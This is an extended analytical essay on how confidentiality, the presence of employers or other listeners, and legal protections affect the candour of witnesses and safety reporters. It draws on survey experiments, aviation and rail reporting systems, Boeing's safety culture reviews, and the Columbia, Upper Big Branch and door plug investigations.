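In an interview survey on sensitive subjects, Singer found that people given an absolute assurance of confidentiality answered more of the difficult questions. She also saw signs that asking for a signature before the interview made people more wary, and that asking afterwards was better. These effects were neither large nor consistent, but they favour the US Forest Service's practice of having a witness sign her statement after she has given and confirmed it.

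It is harder for an honest investigator to decide how much to say about what could go wrong. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues described surveys to people online and asked whether they would take part, then tried a real survey by post. Under normal conditions, spelling out the harm that could follow if someone learned their identity or their answers affected people's willingness to take part, but telling them how likely this was to happen had hardly any effect.

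An investigator who warns the technician that the High Court might release her statement may therefore learn less from her. He should warn her anyway. Her consent means little if he has hidden the main risk, and if she later learns of it from a newspaper, every technician she knows will hear about it too. But the experiments suggest keeping the warning short and specific and giving it in an ordinary tone, since two minutes of legal qualifications may do more harm than one plain sentence about the court.

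These studies mostly measured whether people took part or skipped questions. A promise may have a larger or smaller effect on what a witness leaves out of her answers than on whether a householder returns a form.

### Someone else in the room

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of the research, finds that people often misreport sensitive matters. How much they misreport depends heavily on how the survey is run and whether they have anything embarrassing to report. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite the review for the finding that between 30% and 70% of people underreported drug use that clinical tests had confirmed.

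Talking to an interviewer can make people less willing to admit something embarrassing. Kreuter and colleagues asked university graduates about their marks and compared the answers with the university's records. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) reproduces their finding that 83% of those with a poor grade average falsely denied it to a telephone interviewer, while 62% did so online. For a single unsatisfactory grade, the rates were 33% and 20%. These graduates risked only a stranger's good opinion. Investigators should therefore still expect some false denials after removing every legal threat, since it is embarrassing to tell another person that you signed for work you didn't do.

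The effect of a third person on what people admit depends on who that person is. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review of surveys about drugs and alcohol, reports that adolescents admit less in front of a parent. One study found that they admitted more in front of friends, and another found that the presence of a spouse or partner made no difference. A parent can punish a teenager for the answer, while a spouse probably knows it already and friends may be impressed.

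A parent can have this effect without speaking or even hearing the answer. *Capturing Multiple Perspectives in a Multi-actor Survey* (Müller, 2019) notes that earlier studies found young people reported risky behaviour less often with a parent present, even if they filled in the answers themselves. A company lawyer who sits silently through the technician's interview, as the NTSB's conditions allow, could inhibit her in the same way.

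Surveys of women about their home lives show a similar pattern. *Do Estimates of Women's Control over Income and Decisionmaking Vary Across Nationally Representative Survey Programs?* cites research from Pakistan in which women expressed more approval of wife-beating if others could overhear the interview, and a study in which women who lived with their in-laws understated their part in household decisions. In both cases, the people nearby still had some power over the respondent after the interviewer left.

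Almost all of this evidence is seriously flawed because nobody assigned the listeners at random. Parents who insist on sitting in may have stricter homes and better-behaved children, who would then have less to admit. Müller dealt with this by following the same families through four yearly rounds of a German survey of children aged 8 to 15. When she compared different families, parents and children agreed more about the child's behaviour if the parent was present, but the effect disappeared when she compared the same parent and child in years with and without the parent in the room.

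That is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons, including one an accident investigator might make between witnesses who brought a company lawyer and witnesses who didn't, since frightened witnesses may be more likely to bring one. But her result doesn't show that listeners are harmless. She measured whether two accounts agreed, not whether either was true. Also, a ten-year-old's mother already knows about his quarrels with her, while the technician's supervisor may not know what she is about to say about him.

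A listener who knows the facts may even improve the answers. Schröder and Schmiedeberg (2020), in *Effects of Partner Presence During the Interview on Survey Responses*, found that both men and women claimed a smaller share of the housework when their partner was in the room, and couples' shares were less likely to add up to more than 100 percent. A colleague who worked beside the technician might similarly stop her from exaggerating how busy the night was. But interviewing the colleague separately gives the investigator the same check without letting the two accounts mix.

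### More admissions and less care

Researchers often assume that the method that draws the most admissions produces the most accurate answers, because people have a reason to hide an embarrassing fact and little reason to invent one. Fear and colleagues used this argument to conclude that their named forms were the inaccurate ones. The argument is usually sound, but there is evidence against relying on it.

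Lelkes and colleagues (2012) ran three experiments in which college students answered questions either completely anonymously or in a way that could identify them. Anonymity sometimes increased reports of undesirable behaviour or attitudes. It also consistently made the answers less accurate, and students took less trouble over them. Lelkes and colleagues suggest that people who can't be held to their answers have less reason to lie, but also less reason to think carefully.

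Careless answers can be mistaken for confessions. *More is not always better* compared what people said about cheating in a dice game with whether they had cheated. Some participants answered through techniques that use chance to hide what any one person has admitted. One technique reduced false denials but also produced false admissions from people who had played fairly. It would have looked successful in a study that only counted admissions.

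Anonymity can also be too little to make people candid. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson asked people online about their sexuality, privately and anonymously. Some answered directly. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them, which hid their answer to any particular one. The difference in average count between lists with and without the sensitive statement gives the proportion of people it applies to. The hidden method raised the estimated share who did not identify as heterosexual by about 65%. Some people evidently withhold the truth even on an anonymous form, either because they don't trust the form or because they don't like putting the answer down.

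In a named interview, the technician has to account for what she says, which is an advantage here that the comparison of 25% with 74% does not measure. An investigator may still want an anonymous channel to learn that a problem exists, and confidential interviews to learn what it is.

### From a questionnaire to an accident interview

None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk over a particular answer about an accident. The soldiers and police officers came nearest, but they were hiding an illness, not something they had done wrong. The technician has more to lose than a student who once copied an essay, which could make a promise of protection more valuable to her but could also make her disbelieve it. A student loses little if a psychology researcher's promise turns out to be false, whereas the technician has to decide whether to risk her licence on a promise from someone she met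 an hour ago.

A questionnaire also gives a person only one chance to answer. In an interview, she may start with a cautious account and become more candid as she gets to know the investigator, so the students' 25% could be too low for a good interviewer with plenty of time. It could equally be too high for an interview about a colleague's conduct, because describing what happened on the night shift can harm coworkers, whereas admitting to cheating harms nobody else.

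Of these results, the ones about who is listening apply best to accident interviews. Soldiers, police officers and teenagers all held back when giving answers to someone with power over them, and the effect was often large. Given Müller's result, part of that effect may come from differences between people who end up with a listener and those who don't. Still, the technician would probably say more without her employer in the room, and more again if she believed her employer would never read the transcript. The evidence for wording the promise carefully is weaker, so an investigator who can do only one would do better to keep witnesses apart from their employers.

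Researchers could test this more directly without waiting for an accident. They could pay volunteers to do a maintenance task under time pressure, secretly record who skips a required check, and then interview everyone about a fault that follows. The person who decides the volunteers' bonuses would sit in on a random half of the interviews. Because the researchers would know who had skipped the check, they could count false admissions as well as false denials. Losing a bonus is a poor substitute for losing a career, but the experiment would measure what people say aloud to an interviewer who knows their names about something they did wrong at work.

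## Reporting programmes and staff surveys

No study has randomly assigned protection to accident witnesses. But governments have several times changed the protection they give to people who report safety problems, so researchers can compare the number of reports before and after. The people reporting are the same pilots, controllers and mechanics whom investigators interview after an accident, and they face a similar decision about whether to tell an official something that could make them lose their job or licence.

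A count of reports measures candour only indirectly. The number of reports in a year, *R*, is roughly the number of reportable events, *N*, multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one, *q*:

*R* = *N* × *q*

A new promise of confidentiality should change *q*. But *R* also rises when there is more flying or when flying becomes more dangerous, and *q* can rise because news of a crash reminds people that the programme exists. A change in *R* is therefore good evidence about candour only when little else changed at the same time.

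### Why NASA collects reports for the regulator

The FAA began asking pilots for voluntary reports of near collisions in 1959. In an early version of the programme, FAA officials warned that reporting an incident would not prevent disciplinary action based on other information. The Civil Aeronautics Board, another federal agency, withdrew its support because the reports had become repetitive after three years.

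On 1 January 1968, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) granted immunity from enforcement to pilots, controllers and anyone else involved in a reported near collision. The FAA planned the study for one year, but its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1970) extended the immunity to the end of 1971. The FAA then let the immunity lapse but still asked people to report. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) quotes the official explanation that later reports had confirmed the 1968 findings.

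Ending pilots' immunity once the regulator no longer finds it useful is reasonable in a statistical study. It is a bad way to run a warning system, because the next report may describe a hazard that nobody has noticed. Pilots also learned that their immunity would last only as long as it was useful to the regulator.

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had shared the incident within the company, but NASA points out that no system existed for warning other airlines. The lapsed immunity would not have helped, because it covered only near collisions between aircraft.

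The FAA started a broader reporting programme in May 1975 and at first ran it alone. Many people in aviation were reluctant to support it, partly because they doubted the FAA's intentions. In April 1976 NASA took over handling the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which calls itself the "independent honest-broker" (NASA, 2021), has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA does not tell the FAA who filed a report.

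### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle reports. Each report arrives online or by post, and two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. They combine several reports of the same event into one record and choose some records for closer analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details, so up to this point the system is confidential but not anonymous.

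NASA then removes the identification strip, which has the reporter's name and address, and returns it to them as a receipt. The finished record goes into a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the original report, including electronic copies. After that, NASA cannot identify the reporter, even if a court orders it to. Accident investigators cannot easily copy this step, because they may have to defend their findings for years.

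The receipt can also protect the reporter from a penalty. If the FAA discovers a violation on its own, it will not impose a fine or suspension on someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

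These conditions affect who reports. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude while a controller is watching has a strong reason to file, because the FAA may already know and the receipt could save her licence. The technician whose false signature nobody has noticed gains very little, because the waiver wouldn't cover a deliberate violation. Reporting could even expose her, since a false maintenance record can be a crime. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, NASA passed on reports of accidents and criminal activity with the names still attached.

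ASRS receives reports from people who choose to file them, some partly for legal protection. An accident investigator, by contrast, interviews whoever was on shift, including people who would never have filed a report. A successful reporting programme shows that the more willing people will talk under protection, but it is weak evidence of how the least willing would behave in an interview.

### Two million reports

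ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 in total. People probably wouldn't keep reporting in such numbers if the programme regularly betrayed their trust, but the growth doesn't measure how much more candid they have become, because other things have changed too. Flying has grown since 1976, an online form takes less effort than a letter, and airlines' own reporting programmes now send reports to NASA electronically.

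The number of reports filed each year can change for reasons other than pilots' trust in NASA or their candour. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023.

The way an agency classifies incidents can also change the count. In January 1985 the head of the FAA announced that near collisions had fallen from 568 in 1980 to 299 in 1984. A consumer group founded by Ralph Nader had obtained records from three of the agency's nine regions. The records showed that the FAA had labelled about a fifth of 566 incidents "unconfirmed" or filed them as "operational errors" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). GAO, Congress's auditor, later counted 2,610 reported near collisions for 1986 to 1988, or 870 a year. That is almost three times the FAA's figure for 1984, though the actual danger is unlikely to have tripled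 in two years.

### When reports stopped being safe

A drop in reporting after a protection fails is more informative, because the change is sudden and has an identifiable cause. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

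Danish air traffic did not halve in two years, so most of the fall in reports must have come from people deciding not to report. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the chilling effect that ICAO assumes and that the English judges in the Shoreham case treated as common sense. But the figure comes from an authority that wanted the law changed, and a before-and-after comparison in one country can't rule out other causes. It also covers written reports, not interviews.

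The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. The new system, in force from August that year, makes it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports and bars prosecution based on them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaking the secrecy rule is an offence. Officials can therefore be punished for disclosing a report, which may reassure a controller more than a statement of good intentions.

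After two years, a paper for an ICAO conference reported "a clear improvement in reporting". But the same law also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the protection. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence that secrecy encourages reporting than the 1998 fall is that disclosure discourages it.

Dutch controllers also reported fewer incidents after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Controllers' reports of incidents then fell by 50%, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. Eric Kroese, who ran the Dutch air traffic control organisation, told a workshop, "We are still suffering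 because of it."

Kroese was defending his own staff, and a fall of exactly half is probably a rounded figure. Still, seeing colleagues go through a trial that ended without a penalty was apparently enough to deter the Dutch controllers. A safety investigator who assures a witness that she is unlikely to be convicted may therefore not reassure her, because she may fear the trial itself.

Neither case shows how much witnesses would leave out of an interview. A controller can avoid reporting by doing nothing, and usually nobody finds out. A witness has to refuse to answer, lie or leave something out, all of which may be harder than not filling in a form. The loss of candour in interviews could therefore be less than half. It could also be more damaging, because investigators can see a drop in reports from the annual totals but have no similar way to detect what a witness leaves out.

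### Counting derailments as well as reports

American railways tried a version of ASRS in which researchers could also look at accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator, began a pilot of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 and extended it as a safety initiative in 2014. According to FRA (2026), employees can report an unsafe event or condition confidentially and without fear of discipline.

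In the early years, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a government agency with no role in disciplining rail workers, held the reports under a law that protects statistical data. NASA has since taken over. A peer review team drawn from the union, the railway's management and the regulator looks for root causes and recommends changes. Employees learn the outcome of their reports. The first sites were at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, according to FRA.

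Derailments are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to write a report. If reports and derailments rise together, the railway may have become more dangerous. If employees keep reporting while derailments fall, the reports are probably helping managers to fix problems.

The early results were encouraging. Progressive Railroading's *USDOT notes close call reporting system, R&D strides in rail industry* (2012) reported the government's figure of a 31% increase in rail cars moved between incidents, or about 24% fewer incidents per car moved (1 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.76). Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reported that in a later study at one railway, derailments fell by about 15% and all nine measures of safety culture improved. By the end of the demonstration, evaluators had found fewer derailments at three sites, fewer injuries at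 one and fewer disciplinary hearings at two.

The railways had volunteered, and a company willing to share power with its union and regulator may have been improving anyway. People interviewed for the 2012 analysis also said that disciplinary cases had fallen by more than 90%, but a programme that forbids discipline for reported events will reduce discipline by definition. It matters more for interviews that rail workers described mistakes they could have hidden, and did so well enough for the review teams to act.

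Later evaluations have concentrated on keeping the programme going. Vantuono reports in *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified* that researchers at the Volpe Center, part of the US transportation department, reviewed it between September 2022 and June 2024 and found strengths and weaknesses. For an evaluation published in July 2026, Volpe studied a pilot at a large railway by consulting its safety managers and peer review team. They can explain how the programme runs, but an employee who saw a close call and did not report it would know more about why people don't trust it.

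### Reporting to a committee that includes the employer

ASRS keeps reports away from both the employer and the regulator, whereas the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) involves both, along with the union. The FAA published its first guidance on such programmes in January 1997. According to its *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, ASAP was still a test for pilots at one airline in 2000. By 2009 companies had signed 172 agreements, covering mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew as well as pilots.

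An employee sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who forwards it to an event review committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA. All three must agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about the problem. If they accept it, the employee avoids punishment for an honest mistake but may have to take extra training. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) also gives the committee some discretion to accept a late report.

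Requiring a unanimous decision protects the reporter in a way that keeping her apart from her employer does not. The company's representative hears what the reporter did but can't decide the outcome alone, and the union's representative can refuse to agree to a punishment disguised as training. The company, the union and the regulator also learn about the hazard at the same time, so the airline can't easily hide it and the regulator doesn't have to wait for a leak.

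In these reporting programmes, someone from the employer knows, or can find out, who made the mistake. FAA guidance on running the programmes covers sending committee members copies of reports with the names removed, and interviewing employees before accepting their reports. An employee questioned by the full committee would have her employer in the room. She might accept that if employees who had reported mistakes before her had kept their jobs, but a technician in her first month has no way of knowing whether they did.

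ASAP would also be a poor fit for the technician's confession, because it excludes intentional falsification. Like the ASRS waiver, it mainly protects people who made unintentional mistakes. Workers can use these programmes to report a shortcut that worries them, but not to escape the consequences of knowingly signing for work they didn't do. An accident investigator therefore can't assume that a hangar with few reports of false signatures has few false signatures.

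In flight data monitoring, many airlines routinely copy data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as hard landings or unusually steep approaches. The analysts see what the aircraft did but not who was flying. If they need to know why the crew flew that way, they ask the gatekeeper, a trusted person who is often a pilot from the union. Only the gatekeeper can connect the flight to a name. The gatekeeper telephones the crew, asks what happened, and gives the analysts the explanation without the name.

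That call is a small safety interview in which confidentiality, non-attribution and separation all depend on one person, the gatekeeper. The pilot talks to someone who understands the job and cannot fire her, and the airline learns, for example, that controllers had kept the aircraft too high for a normal approach. Removing her name achieves little if the gatekeeper gossips or if only one crew flies the route.

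A gatekeeper works best when nobody else has access to the record that identifies people. He could do less for the night-shift technicians because the airline holds their signed work cards.

### Do employees believe the promise?

People decide whether to report based on what they think will happen to them, which may differ from what the rules provide. Managers often have a higher opinion of the system than their staff do. The FAA's deputy administrator told Paylor (2007) that his organisation had "a very strong safety culture", while an official of the air traffic controllers' union said that it practised "a blame and punishment culture". Both had an interest in how the organisation was seen.

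The evidence on Boeing is more recent and more detailed. After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the company launched Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. Congress required an independent panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel finished its work in February 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, draws on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees and seven surveys by the company and two unions.

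The panel found that Boeing employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and often did not hear what had happened to their reports. Managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline could also be asked to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. The panel recommended a more independent investigation process and an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) at every Boeing site. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

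The panel found that employees generally preferred to tell their own manager about a problem and avoided the formal channels, which complicates the case for keeping managers away. Telling a manager may be sensible when the problem is a badly drilled hole, since the manager can have it fixed that day and the employee has nothing to confess. It is less likely to work when the manager caused the problem. The panel also could not confirm that concerns raised with managers reached Boeing's safety system, so a worker could report a problem without leaving a record for an investigator to find.

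Although many employees doubted that they could report anonymously, Boeing said in 2024 that reports to Speak Up had risen by 500% in a year, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. That was shortly after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, which had drawn wide press coverage of the company's quality problems. Boeing now says that reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, "reflecting growing trust in the process".

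Reports may have risen because employees trusted the system more, because Boeing made safety training mandatory and improved its reporting tools over the same period, or because the publicity persuaded employees that someone would finally read their reports. A 500% increase means six times as many reports, more than the later fourfold figure. The two figures cover different periods, but they would fit a surge after the blowout that has partly subsided.

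Staff surveys include direct questions about trust, but the answers are biased when the employer runs the survey. Someone who fears retaliation from Boeing has a reason not to say so on a Boeing form, just as the Australian police officers told their force less than they told outside researchers. In a 2022 survey, a quarter of the staff still said they feared retaliation, which Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, told The Spokesman-Review was "a terrible result". If the survey was biased, the true share was probably higher.

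Boeing's newer results are better but less specific. In 2025 it surveyed more than 900 employees about improper interference in their work, with a 62% response rate, and reported a statistically significant improvement since 2022. In a company-wide survey that November, 79% said they were proud to work there, up from 67% nine months earlier. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) adds that answers to every repeated question had become more positive. It does not say how many employees felt safe raising a concern, which would be far more useful to an investigator than the figure for pride.

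The independent panel also had difficulty getting candid answers. Boeing arranged the logistics for the panel's interviews, and some employees said that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Some panel members thought that employees treated the interviews as an audit. Even if the lawyers only explained what the panel was for, hearing from them is unlikely to have made employees more willing to criticise their managers, so the panel probably heard less about retaliation than employees could have told it.

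## Accident inquiries in which separation held or failed

Reporting programmes mostly collect accounts of near misses. After a disaster, witnesses have more to fear, and more people demand to know what they said. Four American inquiries dealt with that pressure in different ways. Their documents establish a good deal about the accidents, but much of what people say about the witnesses' candour is inference.

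### *Columbia*, 2003: private interviews and an angry Congress

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had struck its left wing 81 seconds after launch. During the 16-day flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Some of the most important witnesses would therefore have to explain their own decisions.

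NASA appointed Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, to chair the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which grew to 13 members. According to the board's *The Investigation* (2003), only people with Gehman's written authorisation could interview witnesses. In late February he asked NASA to stop the senior shuttle managers involved in the flight from running or supporting the inquiry, and NASA reassigned several people. NASA's inspector general could attend the board's proceedings on request, except those involving confidential statements. The board refused to keep its files on a NASA-owned computer system and had the Justice Department set up separate databases, including one for interviews.

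Witnesses did not take an oath. Investigators recorded and transcribed their statements, the witnesses signed the transcripts, and only the board's members and a few support staff could read them. The one exception was that the board would notify NASA and Congress if it found evidence of criminal activity or wilful negligence, even in a confidential statement. A manager who had turned down a request for pictures would have had to guess whether anyone might call that wilful negligence.

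Gehman said in April that "we're going to find things out that they wouldn't say in public", according to Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003). He gave the example of a witness revealing that a meeting had been a sham and that people had not felt free to speak up. The board would have to corroborate such a claim before using it, so an employee who was merely angry with his boss could not get an accusation into the report.

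The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists three unsuccessful requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to find out more about the damage. After a manager telephoned the Defense Department, it began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, had the search stopped. Her team discussed the foam strike on 24 January, but the official minutes did not mention it.

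Investigators could reconstruct most of this from e-mails, logs and a transcript of the meeting, which would all have existed without any promise to witnesses. Interviews probably contributed more to the account of a meeting on 27 January, when a manager called several engineers to his office and asked whether they agreed that the damage did not endanger the flight. They all agreed. The board adds that they knew most structural engineers at the space centre still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to meet their managers' demand to show that pictures were "mandatory". Minutes would have recorded only the agreement. The rest most likely came from somebody who was there, although an e-mail could also have revealed it.

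NASA's official briefings would have been a poor substitute for talking to staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concluded that the agency's description of its own safety culture "did not reflect reality". That is a good reason to question employees away from the people who prepare the briefings, but it does not show how much of what employees said depended on confidentiality. Gehman's claim that the board would get deeper than a public inquiry was a prediction, because the board was still interviewing witnesses when he made it.

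Congress objected to being denied the testimony. According to SpaceNews, Gehman first told leaders of the House Science Committee that he would share information from the interviews, then wrote that they could not see the testimony. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2003), Senator Ernest Hollings asked whether Gehman had promised witnesses confidentiality. Gehman said that he had, but that the committee might still get access, and Hollings replied that he was not clear yet.

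In CNN's *Interview with Representative Bart Gordon* (2003), Gordon said he needed the information but would accept it without names. He had good reason to want to check the board's work, because NASA had appointed the people investigating it.

Secrecy News' *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (2003) reported that NASA had hired the board's five civilian outsiders as employees, which allowed the board to avoid a law requiring advisory committees to meet in public. The board said that its members needed the protection from lawsuits that federal employees have. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter, objected to the idea that nobody could investigate such an accident honestly in public, though he did not question the members' honesty. He pointed to the commission on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which had questioned officials publicly and under oath.

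The *Challenger* inquiry only partly supports his argument. Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, first told the commission the most damaging fact, that the company's engineers had opposed the launch, in a closed session. He and others later testified in public. His employer then took away much of his responsibility and restored it only after pressure from Congress. The public hearings let everyone judge the evidence, but they did not prevent retaliation.

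The House Science Committee's *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) describes the compromise Gehman reached with Congress in June. The committee's chairman and senior minority member could each read the full statements and appoint up to four staff to read them. Other members needed permission from either of them. Readers could take handwritten notes but could not keep copies or publish anything that would identify a witness. The Senate committee got the same terms, so up to 20 more people could read the statements, not counting other members.

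Gehman had warned that a chilling effect on later witnesses "will certainly occur" if anyone released the statements publicly, though the evidence does not support that certainty. The committee's leaders replied that court rulings protecting such statements from litigants did not bind Congress, but they agreed to the limits for this inquiry alone. The board had kept its promise not to publish, but the agreement gave witnesses no say in whether Congress could read their statements. An investigator who knows that legislators may demand the transcripts should tell witnesses so before they speak.

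### Upper Big Branch, 2010: closed interviews and silent executives

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) investigated with the state's mine safety office and an independent panel appointed by the governor. MSHA enforces the law and can fine mining companies, so its investigation served enforcement as well as safety. It had also inspected the mine before the explosion, so its own conduct was in question.

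The agencies decided to interview witnesses in private and began with some of their own inspectors, according to SEJ's *UMW, Upper Big Branch Families Sue To Open Investigation*. These inspectors worked for the same agencies as the investigators questioning them.

The United Mine Workers union and the estates of two dead miners sued to have their representatives present at the interviews and to obtain public hearings, according to the West Virginia Record's *Investigators can interview UBB witnesses privately, Berger says*. Families had chosen the union to represent them in the investigation, though the mine was not unionised. A union representative might have reassured miners who distrusted the government but alarmed those who feared that Massey would take them for union supporters.

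Insurance Journal's *Judge Nixes Union Lawsuit Over Massey Mine Probe Interviews* (2010) reported that MSHA's reasons for excluding them included protecting witnesses' confidentiality and avoiding interference with a criminal investigation. MSHA's lawyer argued that releasing sensitive information too early could compromise testimony, while the union's lawyer said the whole community wanted an open process, according to the West Virginia Record's *UBB investigation not for private litigants, U.S. attorney says*.

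Judge Irene Berger dismissed the case ten days after it began, ruling only that she lacked jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Court rules in favor of MSHA in UMWA challenge to public hearings* presented the dismissal as a victory, but Berger had not considered whether miners would say more in private.

Witnesses in the Upper Big Branch inquiry got a weaker promise of confidentiality than those in the *Columbia* inquiry. Safety+Health's *Upper Big Branch hearings, documents on hold per DOJ request* reports that MSHA planned to publish the interviews, except where a witness asked for confidentiality, and to hold public hearings afterwards. International Coal News reported that Patricia Smith, the Labor Department's chief lawyer, predicted the investigation would be the most open in MSHA's history.

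The U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by Solicitor of Labor M. Patricia Smith* records that prosecutors then asked MSHA to postpone the hearings and hold back the transcripts. Smith agreed. A miner who wanted privacy may have welcomed the delay, but he also learned from it that prosecutors were interested in the interviews.

Prosecutors could still use an interview that was kept out of the newspapers. They charged the mine's security chief with lying to investigators about whether guards warned the mine when inspectors arrived, and a jury convicted him in 2011. Most use restrictions would also have allowed that prosecution, because they protect only people who tell the truth. But a frightened witness may not know which guarded answers investigators would consider lies.

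Several witnesses, including senior Massey executives, declined to be interviewed. MSHA says they relied on the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. PBS NewsHour's *One Year Later, Massey Mine Disaster's Wounds Linger* quotes Ellen Smith, who edited a newsletter on mine safety, as saying that such refusals were not unusual early in a case. She said company lawyers told people at MSHA hearings that they didn't have to cooperate.

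Private interviews also limited MSHA's power to make anyone attend, because federal law let it issue subpoenas only for public hearings. The state could issue them, but witnesses could still invoke the Fifth Amendment. Coal Age's *Officials Re-enter UBB Mine, Congress Hears Testimony* (2010) reports that Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day of Berger's ruling. He later declined to answer the investigators' questions. Privacy therefore did not persuade the executives to talk, since they had more reason to fear prosecutors than their employer. A ban on using their statements against them might have helped, but few people would have wanted to offer one after 29 deaths.

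NPR's *Mine Disaster Probe Finds Intimidation, False Papers* (2011) reported federal findings that Massey managers had intimidated miners and that the company had kept hazards out of its official safety records. Investigators could check the false records against Massey's internal ones, but they depended much more on miners' accounts for evidence of the intimidation.

The closed interviews may not explain all of that testimony, since some miners were evidently willing to talk in public after the explosion. In May 2010 the miner Stanley Stewart told a public congressional hearing that workers believed they would become targets if they complained about safety. The closed interviews may have brought in others who would not have spoken publicly, but there is no way to know how many.

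The most revealing failure came from the government. In June 2010 the investigators interviewed Stephen Gigliotti, a longtime MSHA employee who had once supervised the district. Patrick McGinley, a lawyer on the governor's panel, asked how MSHA had handled earlier methane leaks at the mine. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Derek Baxter, a lawyer on MSHA's team, tried to stop the questions and then to keep his objections out of the public record. Davitt McAteer, who led the governor's panel, called this "unfortunate".

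Gigliotti worked for MSHA, one of the agencies questioning him, and its lawyer was in the room. The investigators had kept Massey away from him, but that did not separate him from his own employer. McGinley's presence mattered because he had no reason to protect MSHA. The transcript mattered too, because without it outsiders could not have learned what Baxter had done.

Miners also had reason to worry about what would happen after the interviews. Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey in 2011 and kept two executives who had been directly responsible for Upper Big Branch. Alpha said they had technical jobs and no direct authority over mining, but that might have only partly reassured a miner who had described their conduct.

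### The Boeing door plug, 2024: a list of names

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. The NTSB found that the four bolts that hold the plug in place had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug the previous September for repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody made the record that Boeing's procedures required.

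Without the record, investigators had to ask the people who might have done the work. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee on 6 March that Boeing had still not given her agency the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing said it had already named some employees, and it supplied the full list that day.

A week later Homendy wrote to the committee's leaders. She said she had telephoned Boeing's chief executive to ask who had done the work and that he couldn't tell her. She also warned that attention to the names of front-line workers could harm the investigation by discouraging Boeing employees from giving information. She had told her staff to protect the workers' identities. By then, news organisations had reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation.

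Homendy's request for the names is consistent with her warning about them, because an interviewer has to know whom to interview, while senators and reporters don't. However, she helped draw attention to the names by complaining about the missing list at a televised hearing. She could have pressed Boeing privately for longer, though two months had already passed and the public complaint produced the list within hours.

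The NTSB could promise the workers less than the *Columbia* board had promised its witnesses. Boeing and the machinists' union were parties to the investigation, so their specialists could take part in it. In August 2024 the NTSB published thousands of pages of evidence, including interview transcripts that identified door workers by job rather than by name. This protected their identities from the public, but at the factory, colleagues on a team of about two dozen could often recognise a speaker from the details.

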